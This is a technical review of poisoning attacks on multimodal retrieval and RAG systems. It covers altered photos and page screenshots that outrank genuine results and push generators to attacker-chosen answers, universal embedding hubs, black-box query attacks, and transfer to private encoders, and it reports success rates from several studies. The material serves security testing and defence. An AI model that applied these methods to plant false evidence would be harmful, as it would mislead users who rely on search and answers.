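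With 30,000 photos in the knowledge base, the attack's end-to-end success rate ranged from 40.16% to 65.40% across six generators, two photo collections and all the retrieval methods. The choice of generator made little difference. In the caption-based system with MS COCO photos, each generator's lowest rate was between 40% and 43%, and switching to the captioning model that most helped the attacker raised each rate by about 15 points. Operators therefore can't expect much protection from replacing the generator with another current model.

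The kind of edit had a larger effect. When the generator received the picture directly, it gave the attacker's answer for 86.9% of colour changes, 83.0% of object replacements, 58.0% of changes in the number of objects and 53.9% of changes in their arrangement. Liang and colleagues suggest that the last two kinds of edit require more precise reasoning about number and space, which would make the false evidence harder for a generator to interpret. A test that uses only colour changes would therefore overstate the danger for a system whose users mostly ask about quantities or layouts.

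The attack is also limited to facts that a picture can show. It can change the colour of a bird or the words on a sign, but it can't easily give a false date for a battle or dose for a medicine unless the source is a picture of a document, such as a scanned page.

### Overriding what the model already knows

A poisoned picture can mislead a generator even when it already knows the right answer. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, when a generator had answered correctly without retrieval, the poisoned picture changed its answer to the attacker's 62.4% of the time on average. The rates ranged from 59.6% for Llama 4 Maverick to 65.1% for Kimi-K2.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 60.7% and GPT-5.4 at 64.9%.

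The published averages imply that the attack succeeded on about 77% of the questions that the generators had answered wrongly on their own, only about 15 percentage points more than on those they had answered correctly. The difference is small partly because RAG is meant to let retrieved evidence override what the model learned in training, which may be older or less detailed. In this test, the generator also received only one picture, with no other evidence to weigh against it.

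But a correct answer without retrieval doesn't prove that the model knew the fact. Some of the questions have only two possible answers, such as whether a bird's beak is thicker than its eye is wide, and a model that only guesses will get about half of those right. False evidence should override a lucky guess more easily than real knowledge, and the results fit this. On the hard questions, which two other models had both answered wrongly without retrieval, the picture overrode 69.1% of the correct answers. On the easy questions, which both of those models had answered correctly, guesses were probably rarer, but the picture still overrode 60.6%.

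## Poisoned page images in document search

An image of a page can contain almost any claim, including dates and doses that a photo can't show. Many document search systems now embed these images directly, so altered pixels reach the encoder. Older systems first convert a PDF to text by recognising the characters, working out the layout, splitting the text into passages and sometimes having a model describe the charts. In those systems, as with captions, altered pixels matter only if they change the resulting text.

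### One embedding per page, or a thousand

*Unifying Multimodal Retrieval via Document Screenshot Embedding* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced DSE, which gives each page a single embedding. A typical CLIP encoder shrinks a page to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 patches that each cover several words, so it misses much of the text. DSE enlarges the page to 1,344 by 1,344 pixels and cuts it so finely that a single letter spans two patches. A vision-language model processes all the patches, and its output at the end of the sequence becomes the page's embedding. The system ranks pages by their cosine similarity to the query, as in ordinary image search.

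On slides, DSE scored 75.3 out of 100 on a ranking measure, while the best retriever that used extracted text scored 59.3. On Wikipedia pages, which are mostly text, DSE ranked a page containing the answer first for 46.2% of questions, compared with 50.6% for a text retriever built from the same language model.

*ColPali* (2024) describes a retriever that keeps a separate embedding of 128 numbers for each of 1,024 patches, plus six for a short fixed prompt. The query also gets one embedding per token. ColPali compares the two sets with a formula called MaxSim:

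score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ qᵢ·dⱼ

For each query token i, MaxSim finds the most similar patch j on the page and ignores the rest. The page's score is the sum of these best matches. Suppose a user searches for "solar output", each word is one token, and a page has only three patches:

| Query token | Heading | Chart | Blank margin | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "solar" | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
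| "output" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The page scores 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. An unrelated page whose patches all have a similarity of 0.2 to both words scores 0.4. If an attacker alters two of its patches so that one reaches 0.85 with "solar" and another reaches 0.80 with "output", the page scores 1.65 and ranks first. In a real model, each patch's embedding also depends on the rest of the page, so the attacker has to optimise the patches together.

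MaxSim probably makes it easy to target a few known words, since a few altered patches can supply the matches. Targeting every query is probably harder, because the page would need a good match for every word users might type. MaxSim also lets an operator see which patch matched each word. A strong match in a blank margin would be a reason to inspect the page.

Newer retrievers still use page images. *DocPC* (2026) describes successors to ColPali that use stronger vision-language models or fewer vectors per page, and *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) tests a ColPali-style encoder built on Qwen3-VL. The attacks below targeted older models.

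### Altering a page for known questions

Zhuang and colleagues tested their attacks on DSE and ColPali using a collection of about 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages. Ma and colleagues had built the collection by running a text search for each question in Natural Questions, a standard dataset, and keeping the top 50 pages. It leaves out much of Wikipedia but includes the pages most likely to compete with a planted one.

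The attack is essentially PGD without a perturbation budget. The attacker changes the page's own pixels, adds a layer of noise, or alters only a margin. To make the first two changes less visible, the attacker can update only the pixels with the largest gradients in each round. These pixels may differ from round to round, so updating 1% at a time can alter much more than 1% of the page over 3,000 rounds. Preparing one page took about 10 minutes for DSE and 20 for ColPali, about as long as Li and colleagues needed per passage with their faster version of HotFlip.

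Zhuang and colleagues made ten groups of ten similar questions. They took the 100 pages that DSE ranked lowest on average and optimised each page for one group at a time. In 3,000 attempts on each retriever, the altered page ranked first for every question in its group. They tested the pages only on the questions used for the optimisation, not on new wordings.

Smaller changes were often enough. In a test with one starting page, updating 0.5% to 1% of the pixels per round put the page in the top five for every question, and so did a 3% margin. ColPali needed smaller changes than DSE.

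### One page for thousands of unseen questions

For a broader attack, the team optimised each page on about 30,000 training questions and scored it on 3,610 others from the same dataset. These are the results for a single planted page:

| Retriever | What the attacker changes | First | In top 10 | In top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | The page's pixels | 11.8% | 41.9% | 70.0% |
| DSE | Added noise | 11.4% | 41.0% | 69.0% |
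| DSE | Margin only | 10.8% | 40.0% | 68.0% |
| ColPali | The page's pixels | 10.3% | 26.4% | 52.0% |
| ColPali | Added noise | 2.1% | 8.9% | 27.9% |
| ColPali | Margin only | 2.7% | 9.9% | 28.3% |

With DSE, one page reached the top ten for about 1,500 questions but ranked first for only about 425, so the result depends heavily on k.

Altering only the margin worked almost as well on DSE as altering the whole page, because a change anywhere can move the page's single embedding. On ColPali, altering the margin worked much less well. This may be partly because the margin contains only some of the patches that can match a query, but that can't be the full explanation, since the added noise covered the whole page and worked no better.

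All these changes were easy to see. When Zhuang and colleagues limited them, success on unseen questions fell, and no version was both hard to notice and highly effective. But small changes are enough for a few known questions, which are usually all that someone promoting a page cares about.

### Compared with attacks on text

Zhuang and colleagues state that these success rates notably exceed those of equivalent attacks on text-only retrievers, but they give no figures for the comparison. Earlier text attacks used the same set of questions, so a rough comparison is possible. When Li and colleagues reran the original HotFlip attack with one planted passage among 2.7 million, it reached the top 20 for these shares of the questions:

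| Text retriever | In top 20 |
|---|---|
| Contriever | 80.1% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned for search | 48.4% |
| ANCE | 1.0% |
| DPR | 0.0% |

The pixel attack on DSE did far better than the text attacks on ANCE and DPR, but worse than the one on Contriever. With ten planted passages, success rates still range widely, from about 2% for one version of DPR to 92% for Contriever, according to *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024). Newer text retrievers built on large language models also differ substantially from one another, according to *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026).

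The choice of encoder therefore makes at least as much difference as the choice between pixels and text. A fairer test would attack a page retriever and a text retriever built from the same language model, using the same documents, questions and computing time. Ma and colleagues have made most of the materials for this test, including a text version of the Wikipedia collection.

### The same page in other collections

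Zhuang and colleagues also took a page optimised on the Wikipedia questions and planted it, unchanged, in ten other document collections. The table shows how often the page reached the top five results in six of these collections under the attack that changes the page's own pixels.

| Collection | Pages | DSE | ColPali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned industry documents | 500 | 69.2% | 20.2% |
| Infographics | 500 | 52.8% | 36.6% |
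| French tables | 210 | 2.5% | 15.4% |
| Documents about AI | 1,000 | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| Financial reports | 1,600 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| French environmental reports | 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The high rates need careful interpretation because these collections are tiny compared with the Wikipedia one. A page ranked at random would reach the top five for 1% of queries among 500 pages and 2.4% among 210. The DSE result on French tables is therefore no better than chance.

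The team suggests that the attack fails where the documents and questions differ most from the Wikipedia ones, for example because they are in French. But language alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the attack on ColPali did better on the French tables than on six of the eight English collections. The similarity of the pages within a collection may matter more. *ColPali* explains that several of these collections each cover one topic, so their pages resemble one another. Many pages then closely match a question about AI, and a planted page must outrank nearly all of them. Financial reports also resemble one another.

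Planting 100 pages raised DSE's rate on the AI documents from 4% to 54%. But the planted pages then made up 9% of the collection, so an operator would almost certainly notice them.

### Controlling the answer as well

Zhuang and colleagues stopped at retrieval. Shereen and colleagues attacked a complete RAG system. They optimised one page image x for retrieval and generation at once, using the loss

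L = λ_R · L_R + λ_G · L_G

L_R = Σ S(other question, x) − Σ S(targeted question, x)

L_G = Σ CE(attacker's answer to a targeted question) + Σ CE(correct answer to another question)

S is the retriever's similarity score, which is MaxSim for ColPali and cosine similarity for the other retrievers. CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the generator is likely to write the given answer. Lowering the loss makes the page rank higher for the targeted questions and lower for the others. It also makes the generator more likely to give the attacker's answer to the targeted questions, without disrupting its answers to the others. When the attack targets every question, the terms for other questions drop out. The attack weighted retrieval twice as heavily as generation (λ_R = 2, λ_G = 1), and the optimisation ran for 250 rounds.

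The team set the perturbation budget at 8/255 after testing different budgets on CLIP, where 8/255 was enough for nearly complete success. CLIP was the easiest encoder to attack, so the choice may understate what an attacker could do to the other two, ColPali and GME (a vision-language encoder with one embedding per page).

In the table, the first figure is how often the altered page ranked first and the second is how often it reached the top five. Both are averages over three generators, and the attacker knew all the models.

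| Target | CLIP | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 100% / 100% | 53% / 93% | 73% / 100% |
| Two unrelated questions | 100% / 100% | 57% / 77% | 47% / 63% |
| Five neighbouring questions | 83% / 85% | 15% / 64% | 21% / 60% |
| Every question | 95% / 100% | 0% / 5% | 0% / 16% |
| Every question, second collection | 72% / 97% | 5% / 6% | 0% / 11% |

The main collection was the same 1,000 AI pages that Zhuang and colleagues used. The second was 1,538 pages of restaurant companies' sustainability reports. In that collection, a page poisoned to target a single question ranked first every time with all three encoders. Each collection's single-question rate comes from only one question, so the difference between collections may only mean that one question was easier to attack than the other.

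CLIP looks by far the most vulnerable, but the poisoned page also had less competition from relevant pages there. Before the attack on every question, CLIP ranked a relevant page first for only 21% of the test questions, compared with 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME.

The two aims also compete for the same small pixel changes. Shereen and colleagues gave each generator only the altered page and measured how closely its answer to the single targeted question resembled the attacker's. The average similarity was 0.89 to 1.00 for pages optimised against CLIP, but 0.55 to 0.80 for those optimised against ColPali. Attacks that failed completely scored about 0.46, so some of the ColPali pages barely changed the answer.

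An attacker who can skip retrieval has an easier task. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) reports that small changes across a page, or a patch in one part of it, can make document-reading models give answers the attacker chose to several questions at once. In those tests, the attacker knew the model and gave it the altered page directly. The tests therefore resemble a user uploading a forged invoice to an assistant, but not an attacker who must first get a page retrieved.

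### Pages made by an image generator

Shereen and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no gradients. They told GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash which document collection, encoder and generator the target system used, then asked for an image that would be retrieved for a given question and lead to a given false answer. This was the most successful attack for an attacker without access to the models, because the optimised pages had failed on encoders they were not made for.

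| Image generator | First, CLIP | First, ColPali | First, GME | Similarity to the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0.40–0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.63–0.88 |

Gemini's images ranked first at least as often as the optimised pages on all three encoders, but hardly changed the answers. GPT-5's images ranked first less often but changed the answers more. The tests used only one question and, judging by the rates, about five images per generator, so this difference may not hold in general.

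The team attributes the partial success to the words in the images, which both the encoder and the answering model can read. A page that displays the question's subject and a false answer is relevant to the question, so the retriever ranks it highly without any hidden signal. Pages made this way ranked first 48% of the time when they targeted two unrelated questions with different false answers, but 1% of the time for five neighbouring questions and never when they targeted all questions, because an image has room for only a few false statements.

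If nobody checks the sources, an attacker could just type a false statement into a document and save it as a PDF. Anyone who opens that page can read the false claim, whereas an optimised page with pixel changes limited to 8/255 looks almost unchanged. A tester should include a typed page as a control, because a pixel attack that does no better has little practical value.

### Reconciling the two studies

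One study found that a single page could reach the top ten for a large share of unseen questions, and the other found almost no success against every question on ColPali or GME. Their tests differed in several ways:

| | Zhuang and colleagues | Shereen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change | No limit | 8/255 |
| Rounds of optimisation | 3,000 | 250 |
| What the page has to do | Rank highly | Rank highly and change the answer |
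| Questions used to optimise | About 30,000 | About 40 to 80 |
| Questions used to score | 3,610 | About 10 to 20 |
| Pages in the main collection | About 1.2 million | 1,000 |
| Headline result | Top 10 | First place |

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two teams comes from the choice of collection, although the most obvious advantage for Zhuang and colleagues' attacker is the lack of a limit on pixel changes. Both teams tested ColPali on the AI pages, in slightly different versions, and both attacks were weak there. Zhuang and colleagues' page reached the top five for 12% of questions, and Shereen and colleagues' page, with changes limited to 8/255, did so for about 5%. Zhuang and colleagues had optimised theirs on Wikipedia questions, while Shereen and colleagues used questions about the AI pages themselves.

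The sample is also small. On Wikipedia, the strongest attack on ColPali ranked first for 10% of questions. If the true rate on the AI pages were also 10%, a test with 20 questions would find no successes about 12% of the time. The zero success rates are good evidence that ColPali and GME resist this attack much better than CLIP, but they don't show that a universal attack is impossible. A useful next test would try a range of budgets on ColPali and GME, with several hundred questions from the target collection.

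### Whether a smaller modality gap explains the resistance

Shereen and colleagues think ColPali and GME resisted the attack because they have a smaller modality gap than CLIP. They plotted each model's embeddings of 100 questions and pages in two dimensions. CLIP's questions and pages formed separate clusters, while those of ColPali and GME were mixed together, with most questions near the correct page. The researchers argue that an image can be close to one cluster of questions, but not to questions scattered among the pages.

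This fits the earlier calculation for adversarial hubs, which outscored ImageBind's genuine pairs because those pairs matched weakly. With one embedding per page, an image's average cosine with the questions can't exceed ‖c‖, the length of the questions' average embedding. If ‖c‖ were 0.45 and genuine pages averaged 0.70, even a perfectly placed image would usually rank below the right page. A smaller gap can protect an encoder by raising the scores of genuine matches. Two-dimensional maps distort distances, so a tester should measure ‖c‖ and the genuine scores directly, which doesn't require running an attack.

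But the gap is unlikely to be the only cause. DSE, like GME, uses one language model for both questions and pages, which should keep its gap small, yet a heavily altered page reached its top ten for 41.9% of the Wikipedia questions. CLIP's weakness may also come from how poorly it reads page text. Attacking a version of CLIP fine-tuned for page search, like the one Ma and colleagues trained, would help separate the two explanations.

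ColPali's resistance also depends partly on MaxSim. Shereen and colleagues replaced the best match for each query token with the average over all patches, and the universal attack's first-place rate rose from 0% to 25%. With M patches, the score becomes

Σᵢ (1/M) Σⱼ qᵢ·dⱼ = (Σᵢ qᵢ) · (1/M) Σⱼ dⱼ

which compares one vector for the query with one for the page. The attacker can then aim the page's average at the typical query, as with an ordinary hub. Making all the patches point the same way also lengthens that average and raises the score. When the team used the cosine of the two averages, which removes the advantage of length, the rate was only 5%. On a test set of about 20 questions, these rates amount to roughly five successes and one.

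## When the attacker does not know the encoder

Someone who can upload an image to a search system often does not know which encoder it uses. The attacker can prepare the image on a substitute model, called a surrogate, and hope the attack transfers to the real one. They can also use several surrogates at once, send trial images to the target and adjust them, or make an image that ranks well without any optimisation. Vis-Poison's edited photos and the pages made by image generators are examples of the last approach.

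| Preparation | What the attacker needs | What a tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| One surrogate | A public encoder similar to the target | Whether that model is a good enough substitute |
| Several surrogates | A range of public encoders | Whether the attacker has to identify the encoder |
| Repeated queries | Embeddings or similarity scores from the target | Whether seeing the encoder's outputs makes up for not knowing its parameters |
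| No encoder | An image editor or image generator | How much of the success comes from what the picture shows |

### Results that seem to conflict

Published transfer results range from nearly complete success to no success. The table gives the share of targeted queries for which the planted image ranked first. The hub results are from Zhang and colleagues, the page results from Shereen and colleagues, and the generated-picture results from Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MM-POISONRAG*.

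| Planted image | Target encoder | Attacker knows the encoder | Attacker uses other encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal hub | ImageBind | 85.1% | 76.9% |
| Universal hub | OpenCLIP, vision transformer | 84.4% | 76.2% |
| Universal hub | OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 0.1% |
| Universal hub | AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 0.2% |
| Page for one question | CLIP | 100% | 0% |
| Page for one question | ColPali | 53% | 0% |
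| Page for one question | GME | 73% | 0% |
| Generated picture for one question | OpenCLIP | – | 52.8% |

For the hubs, the team used three of the four encoders as surrogates and the fourth as the target. The attacker maximises the average

(1/K) · Σₖ cos(fₖ(x), cₖ)

where K is the number of surrogates, fₖ is the image encoder of surrogate k, and cₖ is the average embedding of the sample captions in that surrogate's space. Each surrogate needs its own average because the embeddings of different encoders are not comparable.

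Two of the hub results are high because the attacker had nearly the right model. ImageBind keeps the core image encoder of OpenCLIP's vision transformer and adds other kinds of input, and the two models perform almost identically without an attack. Whenever one was the target, the other was among the surrogates. The loss of 8 percentage points probably arose because the same pixel changes also had to suit two other encoders.

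On the other two encoders, the hubs did better than a random image, but not by enough to matter. A random image would rank first for 0.02% of captions and have a median rank of about 2,500, while the hubs had median ranks of 764 and 597. The two OpenCLIP models share a name and a training method, but a hub made with one of them in the ensemble almost never ranked first on the other.

Narrower hubs also transferred between the related models. With ImageBind as the only surrogate, word hubs ranked first for 26.1% of their targeted captions on OpenCLIP and topic hubs for 100%, nearly the same as on ImageBind. Zhang and colleagues found much weaker transfer between other pairs and concluded that success depends on similar architecture. But the nearly identical scores suggest that ImageBind and OpenCLIP also share trained parameters, and this test can't separate the effect of shared parameters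 from that of similar architecture.

### How much the picture contributed by itself

The summary of *MM-PoisonRAG* reports that the attack transfers across four retrievers, but the paper's experiments name three: CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. The attack generates an image to match the question and the false answer, then alters its pixels. The image may rank first even before the alteration, so only the increase in success afterwards shows that the alteration transferred.

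Ha and colleagues report both figures for images altered using CLIP. They also repeated the test with image captions from Mistral 7B, a weaker language model. The figures are for 125 questions, with only the top result retrieved.

| Caption written by | Encoder | Picture first, before alteration | Picture first, after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | CLIP | 36.0% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4 | OpenCLIP | 44.8% | 52.8% |
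| Mistral 7B | CLIP | 25.6% | 100.0% |
| Mistral 7B | OpenCLIP | 24.8% | 69.6% |

With GPT-4's captions, altering the pixels added 53 percentage points on CLIP but only 8 (ten questions) on OpenCLIP. Most of the apparent transfer came from pictures that matched the question before they were altered. With Mistral's captions, altering the pixels added 45 points on OpenCLIP, so the changes can transfer between these encoders.

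The difference may have little to do with the captions, because the altered pictures also reached 100% on CLIP in two further runs that used GPT-4's captions with other image generation settings. The first run may have produced a weaker alteration. Whatever the reason, a tester who reported only the results after alteration would miss how much the contribution from altering the pixels varied.

The starting image also helps explain why Shereen and colleagues found no transfer. They deliberately started with pages that were irrelevant to every question, so any match had to come from the pixel changes. Their encoders also come from three different model families, while CLIP and OpenCLIP are closely related. The result is good evidence that small changes to an irrelevant page don't transfer between CLIP, ColPali and GME. However, it comes from a single question and doesn't show that a page with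 relevant content would fail.

### What several surrogates cost

Using several surrogates makes it more likely that one of them resembles the target, but the same small pixel changes then have to work on all of them. Shereen and colleagues optimised a page for several encoders and generators at once, including the ones in the target system. For a single question, the page still ranked first every time on CLIP, but only 40% of the time on ColPali. On GME it never ranked first and reached the top five 20% of the time. An attacker who knew that the target was GME could get the page ranked first 73% of the time and into the top five every time.

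Targeting every question with one page was even harder. The page built with the ensemble ranked first for 7% of the questions on CLIP and for none on the other two encoders. When the ensemble did not include the target's models, the attack failed in every case, including for single questions.

The team also tested attackers who knew only part of the system. When the attacker used the right encoder but the wrong generator, the page for a single question ranked first 76% of the time, but the system's answers were no closer to the attacker's intended answers than in failed attacks. When only the encoder was wrong, the retriever never returned the page. Replacing either model would therefore have stopped this attack, although replacing only the generator would have left the page in the search results.

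Optimising an image harder against a surrogate encoder can make it transfer less well to other encoders. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, took an earlier attack, which pushes an image and its caption apart, and removed its last stage. The shortened attack separated them slightly less on the surrogate, but its success on a CLIP model rose from 44.1% to 48.3%. A tester should therefore keep several versions of an image and compare them on an encoder not used in the optimisation.

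### The Pinecone test

Of these tests, the one closest to an attack on a real private encoder used an image search application that Pinecone published as an example for developers. The application runs on a proprietary variant of CLIP. Zhang and colleagues made hubs using OpenCLIP's vision transformer, added them one at a time to a gallery of 200 bird photos, and searched the gallery with other bird photos.

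| Encoder searched | Right species first, no hub | Hub first | Hub in top 3 | Hub in top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinecone's CLIP variant | 25.4% | 7.5% | 21.4% | 31.7% |
| OpenCLIP, vision transformer | 59.5% | 4.1% | 34.6% | 61.0% |

A random photo would reach the top five for about 2.5% of searches, so the attack clearly transferred, but its top-five success rate was only about half that on the encoder used to prepare it. The higher rate for first place is probably due to Pinecone's weaker encoder, which more often failed to rank the right species first. When the attacker knew the encoder, a ResNet-50 with similarly poor accuracy, hubs ranked first for 20% of searches.

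Users would hardly have noticed a loss of quality, since the right species still came first in 24.5% of searches with the hub in place. Searching by photo is also the harder case for hubs, as ImageBind's results showed earlier, and the test doesn't cover text searches, where a hub that transfers might do much better. The small gallery, however, makes the top-five rate look worse than it would be in a large catalogue.

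### Asking the target 100,000 times

An attacker who can get embeddings from the target doesn't need a surrogate. Zhang and colleagues adapted Square Attack, a random search originally designed for classifiers. In each round, the attacker changes part of the image at random, asks for the new embedding, and keeps the change if the embedding has moved closer to the average of the sample captions. They allowed 100,000 queries per image and the usual budget of 16/255. The results for text searches of the 5,000-image gallery were:

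| Encoder | Hub first | Hub in top 10 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 0.7% | 15.2% | 121 |
| OpenCLIP, vision transformer | 0.7% | 15.7% | 115 |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 5.0% | 23.4% | 42 |
| AudioCLIP | 4.6% | 22.9% | 61 |

The method did best on the two encoders where the surrogates had failed. Even 0.7% of captions is about 175 searches, more than the strongest natural hub attracted on ImageBind. The results varied greatly. On ImageBind, the standard deviation of the top-ten rate was 16 percentage points, larger than the average. An attacker could make several hubs, compare their similarity to the sample captions and upload only the best.

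At ten queries a second, an attacker can send 100,000 in less than three hours. The bigger obstacle is that an ordinary search page returns a list of results but no embeddings. If a shop uses a commercial embedding service, though, an attacker may be able to buy access to the same service and avoid using the shop's search at all. Zhang and colleagues mention Wayfair's use of Google's embeddings as an example of such a service.

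The attack on JD SnapShop described earlier needed only 200 searches, but it just rearranged a few products already in the results. Moving an unrelated image to the top of thousands of searches is much harder, so an attacker who wants a hub can't count on 200 being enough.

### Breaking a match and winning a search

Many papers on transferable image-text attacks measure how often a correct result disappears. Ren and colleagues count an attack as successful when a correct match drops out of the top k. Their attack, SimVLA, alters a photo by up to 2/255 and replaces one word of its caption. The table shows how often the right photo lost first place in text searches of Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photos. The attacker prepared every attack on a model called ALBEF. The first two columns show older attacks that change only the photo or only the text.

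| Target | Photo only | One word only | SimVLA, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 62.1% | 27.5% | 95.1% |
| TCL, a model of similar design | 8.1% | 28.1% | 72.9% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 13.1% | 43.2% | 60.2% |
| CLIP, convolutional network | 15.2% | 46.1% | 65.9% |

Someone who uploads a photo can't change the words other people search for, so the first column is the most relevant to a poisoned gallery. The rates in that column are low, and they measure only how often a correct result was removed. Making a photo win a search is harder, because its embedding has to move closer to one particular query than every other photo's, while a move in almost any direction can be enough to lose first place. The photo-only attack was basic and had a very small budget, though, so stronger methods would probably do better.

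Replacing a word also changes which result is correct. If "dog" becomes "cat" in a search, a good system should stop returning the dog photo. SimVLA replaces the word that matters most to the match with the picture, so in some of its successful attacks the system may be responding correctly to a different query.

The same problem affects Ren and colleagues' tests on commercial models. They showed the altered pairs to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and asked whether the picture and text matched. They report success rates of 56.4% and 45.2%, but "no" may be the right answer when the text has changed.

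### Commercial models that describe the wrong picture

Attacks that alter only the image now transfer well to commercial models, at least when success means changing a description. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker alters a source image to try to make a model describe it as if it were a target image. A language model compares the descriptions of the two images, and a similarity score above 0.5 counts as success. With three CLIP models as surrogates and a perturbation budget of 16/255, the paper's method, O-Attack, succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6.

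An older attack with the same surrogates and budget averaged 36.2%. A private system that withstands an old transfer attack may therefore still fail against a new one.

O-Attack is based on a comparison of how different models represent the same images. The measure is called centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

Each row of X holds one model's output for an image, and the same row of Y holds the other model's output for that image. Both matrices have the average subtracted from each column. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two models arrange the images in the same pattern, even if one pattern is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other.

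Nie and colleagues found that some of CLIP's late layers resembled those of other models more than its final layer did. They therefore align the image with the target across several late layers, randomly switch off parts of the surrogates during optimisation, and penalise changes that suit some surrogates better than others. Their findings suggest that models can be similar enough for transfer without one being a copy of the other. Sharing an encoder still seems to help, since of the 24 models they tested, the attack worked best, at 95.5%, on LLaVA v1.6, which is built on CLIP's image encoder.

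Average success on six of the commercial models fell from 81.4% at a perturbation budget of 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255.

These rates don't measure retrieval success. Suppose the target image shows a fish stall and the model describes the altered photo as a busy market. That description may be similar enough to the target's to count as a success, but the photo could still rank far below genuine pictures for "fresh salmon". The rates are more closely related to retrieval success in caption-based search, where the system searches the false description itself. A tester can plant the altered images in such a system, let the system caption them, and measure where they rank.

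One pattern may also work on many photos. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) learn a single perturbation for each target image from a small set of photos, then add it to new photos. Their success rate on the new photos exceeded that of the best earlier method of this kind by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0. Both models are now old, and success again means a changed description. But a seller with thousands of listings would need far less computation to reuse a pattern than to optimise every photo.

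### A private encoder built from a public one

A company that fine-tunes a public encoder on its own data keeps the new parameters secret, but an attacker may guess which public encoder it started from. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fairly small number of encoders dominate in practice. A tester should therefore assume that the attacker has the public encoder and that attacks prepared on it will transfer at least partly, until a test on the private encoder shows otherwise.

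How well altered images transfer probably depends on what the fine-tuning changed. If the company retrained only the text encoder, an altered image has exactly the same embedding as before, and only the query embeddings change. If it retrained the image encoder, the outcome is harder to predict. For example, the attention attack on shopping assistants carried over to most of the fine-tuned models but not fully to all of them. Those models were choosing from a page, so the result is only a rough guide to search.

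The most informative test plants three versions of the same image in the private system: one unaltered, one optimised on the original public encoder, and one optimised on the private encoder itself. Suppose they reach the top ten for 2%, 45% and 60% of the targeted queries, respectively. Keeping the parameters secret then lowers the attacker's success rate by only 15 percentage points. If the second version succeeded for only 3% of the queries, secrecy would stop this particular attack, but an insider or anyone else who obtained the parameters could still achieve 60%.

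CKA between the two encoders is an easy first check because it needs only their outputs for the same images. A high value is a reason to expect transfer, but the test with planted images is still necessary if the value is low. The tester should repeat that test with current attacks and whenever the company retrains the encoder. The test should also include at least one ensemble of public models, in case the attacker guesses the wrong original model.

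## What compression, resizing and web collection do to an altered image

In many published attacks, researchers pass the altered picture straight to the encoder. On a live site, software recompresses, shrinks and crops the picture first, and any of these steps can weaken the alteration. How much of the attack survives depends on which copy of the picture the system embeds and whether the attacker designed the alteration to withstand processing.

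### From upload to index

A typical site decodes the uploaded file into pixel values, saves it again in the site's format, and makes smaller copies for listings and previews. The encoder's software then resizes one of these copies, crops it and converts the pixel values to the network's input range. The site may also check for duplicates to remove by comparing the picture with those it already has.

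| Stage | Effect on altered pixels |
|---|---|
| Decoding | Almost none |
| Re-encoding as JPEG | Removes much of a fine pattern and little of a coarse one |
| Making thumbnails | Averages neighbouring pixels or skips most of them, depending on the method |
| Cropping | Removes changes outside the crop and shifts the rest |
| Colour conversion | Can merge slightly different colours |
| Normalisation | None, because it only shifts and rescales the values |
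| Deduplication | None, but it can reject the whole picture |

If a shop compresses the photos it shows to customers but embeds the original files, compression doesn't protect retrieval. A RAG system might embed a thumbnail but pass the original image to the generator. Resizing could then remove changes aimed at the retriever while leaving those aimed at the generator intact.

Deduplication helps only if the attacker starts from a picture that is already in the collection. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, changes completely if one bit of the file changes, so it misses altered copies. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same after small changes to the picture, so it would usually catch these copies. But Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, warn that an attacker can alter a picture to fool a perceptual hash.

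### What JPEG and averaging remove

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, describe JPEG compression in four steps:

1. Separate the picture's brightness from its colour.
2. Store the colour at a lower resolution, because people notice it less.
3. Split the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describe each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. The strength of each pattern is its coefficient.
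4. Round each coefficient to a multiple of some step, with larger steps for finer patterns.

Apart from the colour steps, only the rounding loses information. To see how much, take noise that changes each pixel's brightness independently, typically by 8 grey levels. A coefficient is a weighted sum of the block's 64 pixel values, and the squares of the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The noise therefore gives each coefficient a spread (standard deviation) of

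√( Σᵢ wᵢ² · 8² ) = 8

At quality 75, a common setting, JPEG's standard table rounds the coefficients of the coarsest patterns to multiples of about 5 to 8 and those of the finest to multiples of 50. If a coefficient was zero before the noise was added, the noise changes its rounded value about 71% of the time with a rounding step of 6, 21% with a step of 20 and 0.2% with a step of 50. Compression therefore removes nearly all of the finest noise but leaves much of the coarse noise.

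Shrinking a picture by averaging has a similar effect. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels combines 16 independent changes, which partly cancel out, so the spread falls from 8 to 8/√16 = 2.

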